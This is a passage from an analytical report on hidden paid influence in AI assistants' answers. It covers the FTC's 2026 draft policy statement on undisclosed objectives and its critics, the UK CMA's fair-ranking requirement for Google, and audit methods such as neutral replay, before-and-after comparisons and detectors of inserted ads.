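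The United States has no specific equivalent of point 11a, but Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to AI products. *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post on the FTC's blog by staff attorney Atleson, extended the principle behind the search letters to AI. Atleson wrote that generative AI output should make clear which parts are paid for and which are organic, and that users should know when a commercial relationship is steering them towards a product. This principle would cover a bid inside the retriever more easily than the European rule does, because it does not depend on whether an answer contains rankings or search results. However, the post is a staff member's view, not a rule.

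On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which covers ideological steering, not advertising. In its press release, the FTC (2026) said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". President Trump had ordered the agency to issue a statement about state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, and in the draft the FTC criticises Colorado's law on AI discrimination.

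The argument, as set out in Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) and in passages quoted by Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, runs as follows:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
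2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect that no undisclosed objective is distorting the answers.
3. A company that deliberately pursues such an objective while still marketing its system in this way may be deceiving them. Ordinary errors caused by technical limits do not count.
4. A company can avoid the deception through a clear and prominent disclosure. The further its objective departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be, and a line in the terms of service is not enough.

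The draft's main example is a company that trains a model to correct for what its developers see as "historical injustices". The draft also argues that complying with a state law is no defence, and that Section 5 overrides state laws that conflict with it.

Applying this argument to commercial steering is an inference, but the wording gives it some support. In its summary of the draft, the FTC said that companies should disclose objectives different from those consumers "requested or would otherwise expect". Most shoppers who ask for a good tent would not expect a tent maker's bid to shape the answer. In *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026), the law firm Covington also reads the draft as covering "undisclosed ideological or other objectives". However, the draft mentions profit only to say that a company's motive for deceiving people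 is irrelevant, which is not a rule about paid rankings.

The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the draft policy statement, and comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Adopting it would not create new legal duties, because a policy statement only explains how the agency intends to apply existing law. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

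### Which objections apply to hidden payment

Critics of the draft mostly object to a government agency judging whether AI answers are accurate or biased. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, point out that encyclopedias have long promised accuracy and impartiality without the FTC policing those promises. In their view, the FTC cannot enforce a claim of objectivity without deciding what is objective, which the First Amendment forbids. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) adds the technical argument that developers have to make choices about a model's behaviour during training, so there is no unaltered model whose answers could serve as the neutral standard.

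These objections are much weaker against hidden payment. The FTC can establish that a tent maker paid for a higher score without deciding which tent is best. Szóka and colleagues accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, as it is in search. They also discuss a case in which a court refused to assess the medical claims in a book, partly because the publisher had no commercial interest in the treatments it described. An operator that takes bids from tent makers does have a commercial interest in what its assistant recommends.

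The same difference affects disclosure. American courts give the government more room to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Sayyed argues that the government could not make a company describe its design choices as putting ideology ahead of users. A statement that the Alder's maker paid to influence an answer would be factual, and a company would have trouble calling it controversial.

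An operator could still argue that a bid that slightly changes the sources of a general answer about camping does not make the answer commercial speech. Szóka and colleagues note that, under Supreme Court precedent, an economic motive alone does not make speech commercial. The operator's argument would be stronger for a question about how to stay dry in a tent than for one about which tent to buy.

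The objections about evidence apply more evenly. The draft cites a report that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows reliance, not what users believe about the system's objectives. He wants surveys or similar evidence for each company's claims, and regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as too vague to be promises. In a commercial case, the FTC could point to its earlier work on search and to experiments in which people failed to recognise ads woven into answers. Its case would be stronger against a company that had expressly promised independent answers, as OpenAI has, because the FTC would not need a survey to establish what an express promise implies.

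Sayyed also objects that the draft statement condemns hidden steering towards goals such as equity while exempting some refusals and cybersecurity limits. He would apply one neutral test, under which an undisclosed objective is deceptive only if it departs materially from an expectation the FTC can prove. Hidden payment could meet that test without special treatment. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the NCLC, a consumer law group, instead urges the FTC to abandon the statement, arguing that the statement treats efforts to reduce discrimination as a loss of accuracy.

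Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, which already exist and contain specific instructions. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency of this kind. Publication would expose an instruction to favour certain airlines, like the one in the flight-booking experiments, but not a bid that raises a document's score. The retriever applies the bid before the model receives the document, so the prompt need not mention it.

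## Tests that could show whether payment changed retrieval

To find out whether bids affect what the retriever selects, someone would have to inspect the retriever's inputs, rerun questions with the payments removed, or compare large numbers of finished answers. The first two methods require access that only the operator can give or a regulator can demand. Anyone can collect answers, but it is much harder to work out from them how payment affected retrieval.

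### Keeping payment data out of the retriever

Under information separation, the retriever never receives bids, advertisers' identities or advertising revenue figures. Spending by the Alder's maker therefore cannot lead the retriever to favour the Alder, provided that nothing else it receives depends on that spending. OpenAI makes a claim of this kind about ChatGPT's answering and advertising systems.

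An inspector could first list every input that affects a document's score, including the data that trained the retriever, and trace each one to its source. The inspector could then mark the Alder's maker as a large advertiser in the advertising system, remove the mark, and check that every document keeps exactly the same score. Computer scientists call this property non-interference.

Shared click data could break the separation without anyone noticing. Suppose the product pages for the Alder and the Birch each get 100 clicks a month from ordinary answers, and an advertising campaign brings the Alder's page another 300. If the retriever uses total clicks as a sign of quality, the Alder now looks four times as popular, even though the retriever has received no bid and no list of advertisers. The direct test would not detect this either, because changing the advertiser's mark does not remove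 past clicks.

The operator could leave out clicks on advertisements, but some of the effect would remain, because people who see an advertisement may later click on the organic listing, as in the restaurant experiments. It seems unreasonable to demand that an operator remove the remaining effect, since a billboard could also produce it.

Commercial feeds create a similar problem. Suppose shops that advertise send the operator a product feed every hour, while the crawler visits other shops once a week. The date of a page's last update then nearly identifies the advertisers, and a retriever that prefers fresh pages will favour them. An inspector could check for such stand-ins by testing how well the retriever's inputs predict who advertises. Accurate predictions would justify a closer look but would not prove a leak, because large brands may both advertise more and keep better websites.

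The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has made part of this separation compulsory for Google. Its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, obliges Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its generative AI features. According to a CMA summary (2026), Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has another commercial relationship with it. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR final decision* explains that "publisher" means anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule protects a tent maker's site as well as a newspaper's.

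The rule clearly prohibits using advertiser status as a ranking factor, but it is less clear whether it also prohibits using a click count that advertising has inflated. The CMA gave Google six months to comply, a period that should end in mid-December 2026, and plans to monitor compliance partly through regular reporting.

Google and OpenAI could run all of these checks on their own systems now. The CMA is probably the outsider best placed to ask Google for the results. The requirement does not cover ChatGPT. Other outsiders lack the list of inputs, the training data and the click records.

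### Running the same question without payment

Neutral replay means running the same question through the same system with all payment signals removed. It estimates commercial influence as Qiu and Mei define it, which in symbols is:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. The intervention is π, such as a bid that raises a document's score, and ∅ means no intervention. "Do" means that somebody sets the payment and changes nothing else. Comparing brands that pay with brands that don't would give a different answer, since the brands that pay may also make better tents.

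An auditor with access to the logs, scores and bids could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of questions that users really asked. If the auditor wrote the questions, the operator might recognise them and treat them differently.
2. Restore the index, the model version and the user's settings from the time of each question.
3. Run each question with the original payment signals, and again with those signals removed or set to the same value for every document.
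4. Compare the retrieved documents first, and then the answers.

Suppose the auditor does this for 1,000 questions about tents. The Alder appears in 345 answers with the payment signals and 300 without them, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% interval is:

0.345 − 0.300 ± 1.96 × √(0.345 × 0.655 / 1,000 + 0.300 × 0.700 / 1,000)

This gives a range of about 0.4 to 8.6 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. At the central estimate, payment accounts for 45 of the 345 appearances, or about one in eight.

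Because both runs used the same questions, the auditor can narrow the interval by comparing the results question by question. Suppose the Alder appeared only with payment on 60 questions and only without it on 15. The difference is still 45 questions, but the interval is now 2.8 to 6.2 points, because the calculation ignores the questions where payment made no difference.

Some answers will change by chance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites experiments in which language models gave varying outputs even with their randomness setting at zero, because of details of the arithmetic and how the hardware processes requests in batches. The auditor should therefore run the unpaid version twice. If 15 answers gain the Alder and 15 lose it between the two unpaid runs, a split of 60 to 15 with payment is hard to dismiss as noise. Detecting small effects would still take a lot of computing. If the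 answers are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point effect would take about 33,000 answers from each version.

Comparing the retrieved documents takes much less work and is often more informative. A retriever working on a frozen index should return nearly the same scores every time, so the auditor can see what payment changed before the model generates an answer. If the model receives five documents and payment moves the forum thread about leaking Alders from fifth place to sixth, the comparison shows that the thread was dropped.

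### Why the visible sources are not enough

A replay requires the operator to keep the rewritten queries, the candidate documents and their scores, any payment adjustments, and the text that finally reached the model. The citations under an answer are a poor substitute for these records. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026), who works for a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, refers to research that distinguishes the pages an AI system visits from those it cites. In one of Tannenbaum's own datasets, a GPT model with web search answered 16 questions ten times each, and four of the questions produced no citations in any run. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) notes that AI search products sometimes answer without searching the web, in which case there is no retrieved source to log.

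A citation may not show where a statement came from. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support in the cited sources.

Tannenbaum's data suggest that sources affect which brands an answer mentions. When the same question was repeated, GPT mentioned a brand about 40 percentage points more often in runs that cited the brand's own site, and Gemini about 49 points more often. This comparison excludes runs in which the system had searched for the brand by name, but the other sources could still have differed between runs. An auditor who can rerun the system could determine whether a document affected the answer by removing it, keeping the rest, and generating the answer again. Adding back a document that payment had displaced would show how its absence affected the answer.

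### Whether a neutral version exists

Qiu and Mei warn that commercial framing is hard to distinguish from a model's ordinary biases because both work through emphasis and omission. Critics of the FTC's draft statement similarly argued that no unaltered model exists to serve as a neutral standard. Neutral replay mostly avoids this problem because its baseline can itself be biased. If the model overrates famous tent brands, it should do so in both runs, so the comparison measures only what payment added.

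The objection is stronger when payment has a lasting effect. If an operator charges for inclusion and never crawls the hiking forum, removing the payment signals will not add the forum's threads to the index. A retriever trained on inflated click counts will keep favouring the Alder after the auditor removes the bids. And if the operator trained its model to increase advertising revenue, the auditor would need a second model trained without that goal, which could be very expensive. In these cases, if a replay reveals no difference, the auditor can conclude only that current payment signals had no detectable effect on the sampled answers.

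When an operator favours its own shop, there may be no payment for an auditor to remove. The auditor could instead change which shop the system identifies as the operator's and check whether the recommendations shift to favour that shop.

When an agent chooses which tools to call, a replay has to begin before that choice. Qiu and Mei point out that the choice can determine everything that happens afterwards, since a provider the agent never calls cannot appear in the results. Even then, the auditor can't remove a payment made inside somebody else's server. The per-item annotation that Pouryousef and colleagues propose would at least record the payments that server operators declare.

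An operator could run neutral replays now if it has kept the necessary records. An outsider would need those records, a copy of the index and a way to run the system.

### Comparing answers before and after a campaign

Without such access, a researcher can ask the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, and compare the change in its results with the change for similar companies that did not advertise. Suppose the Alder appears in 30% of answers before its campaign and 38% afterwards, while two rival tents each rise from 30% to 35%. The rivals' rise might come from an update that made the assistant name more tents. Subtracting their 5-point rise from the Alder's 8-point rise leaves an estimated effect of 3 points.

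This subtraction assumes that the Alder would otherwise have changed as much as its rivals did. Companies often start advertising when they launch a product, cut prices or send samples to reviewers, and any of these could affect the answers. A company may also buy GEO when it starts advertising. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that researchers placed content on publishing platforms that AI search often cites, and that the content appeared in both citations and answers. Tang and colleagues, who traced the Chinese network of paid articles, note that auditors who start from the answers cannot tell who produced the cited pages.

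Comparing the Alder with rival tents can also be misleading. If an assistant names only a few tents, a payment that raises the Alder from 30% to 34% might lower a rival from 30% to 26%. The comparison would then show an effect of 8 percentage points, twice the Alder's actual gain.

Updates to the assistant are another problem. An update may explain the shift in ChatGPT's citations that Seer Interactive observed. The UK requirement may help with Google, which will have to give at least 15 business days' notice of changes that may shift rankings significantly, if it can explain what is changing and why. Researchers could then avoid starting a test just before an update.

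Chance variation is also large. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each, from both Germany and the US. Two answers to the same question from the same assistant named a different first item 32% of the time. When two items were close rivals for first place, eight runs were enough to identify the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. ChatGPT's answers often differed even when the search query and cited sites were the same.

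*Don't Measure Once* (2026) recommends at least seven runs per question per day to estimate how often a brand appears. At seven runs, the margin of error for one question was still about 16 percentage points, far larger than the effect in the replay example. Averaging over many questions reduces this error. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend measuring many questions before and after a change, partly because stability varied much more between questions than between topics, assistants or countries.

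A cooperative advertiser could make the test much stronger by choosing at random when to advertise. Suppose the Alder's maker advertises in six of 12 weeks, which can be chosen in 924 ways. If the Alder's lead is larger in the advertised weeks than in any of the other 923 sets of six weeks, the probability of that happening by chance is about 0.1%. Random timing also prevents a product launch or an update from consistently favouring the advertised weeks. Some effects could carry over into the next week through clicks or publicity, so the maker might leave gaps between the weeks.

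Researchers can already run the simpler comparison, and an advertiser could run the random version without the operator's permission. Neither would have the operator's records of when the retriever or model changed. Both comparisons also test only whether buying ordinary advertisements affects the answers. A private deal to raise a document's score might have no start date that outsiders could observe.

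### Software that detects promotional text

Outsiders can also look for advertising language in the answers. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, collected answers from YouChat and Microsoft Copilot and had GPT-4 insert advertisements into some of them. The better of two small models trained on these examples detected 97% of the inserted ads in a mixed test, and 98% of its alarms were correct. GPT-4, without this training, detected 77%, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct.

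Human judges reviewed 50 of those false alarms and thought that 26 did contain advertising. Schmidt and colleagues found that the search engines sometimes copied the promotional style of company websites they had retrieved. A detector can flag such language but can't show whether anyone paid the operator for it.

Newer detectors are better at finding subtle ads. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one set of inserted ads and tested them on ads in other styles. The table compares the original style with ads that newer language models wrote to be both inconspicuous and factual. These ads were usually the hardest to find.

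| Detector | Original ads found | Subtle, factual ads found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT, labelling each word or word part | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each word or word part | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, judging single sentences | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector did very well and raised only about ten false alarms on 4,316 answers without inserted ads, although the lighter detectors would be easier to run on a user's own device. If hidden ads are rare, its false alarms could still outnumber the ads it finds. For example, if one answer in 1,000 contained a hidden ad, then among 100,000 answers the detector would find about 99 of the 100 ads and raise about 220 false alarms.

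All of these tests used ads that a language model had inserted into otherwise unchanged answers. Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real ads generated by language models. Anyone can test a detector now, because the software and training data are available. But nobody outside the operators has a reliable set of real paid and unpaid answers to check it against.

Even a perfect detector of promotional text could not detect that a source is missing. If payment pushes out the thread about leaks, the answer may still contain only accurate, neutral sentences about the Alder. Qiu and Mei call existing measures of answer quality "largely omission-blind" for this reason. A detector may be more useful for helping an auditor choose which answers to replay.

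### Auditor access without helping spammers

An auditor can test the system even though its ranking signals must be kept secret from spammers. The auditor can examine the scores in confidence and publish only the number of questions, the payment signals removed, the average effect and its margin of error. A spammer would learn almost nothing from a report that bids changed 4.5% of answers. Publishing results for each page would be riskier, because a site owner could compare them after each edit.

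Regulators already handle secret evidence in a similar way. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* refers readers to a non-confidential version of the decision behind its requirement on Google. The notice also lets Google depart from the CMA's interpretation of the rules if it can show that its own approach complies. A neutral replay would be a good way to show compliance on payment, though the CMA does not appear to have required one.

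The requirement also gives publishers a way to settle disputes out of court when Google manually excludes them from its index. That would not help the hiking forum if its thread fell from fifth place to sixth, because nobody at the forum would know there was anything to dispute. An auditor checking a random sample could find such a case without a complaint.

The legal route is less certain for ChatGPT because it depends on whether the European Commission designates ChatGPT's search feature as a very large search engine. Even then, OpenAI might dispute whether auditors and researchers could see retrieval scores and bids. OpenAI could also commission a replay voluntarily. A replay could put an upper limit on how much current advertising signals change ChatGPT's answers, but it could not establish that those answers are "independent and unbiased", as OpenAI (2026) describes them.
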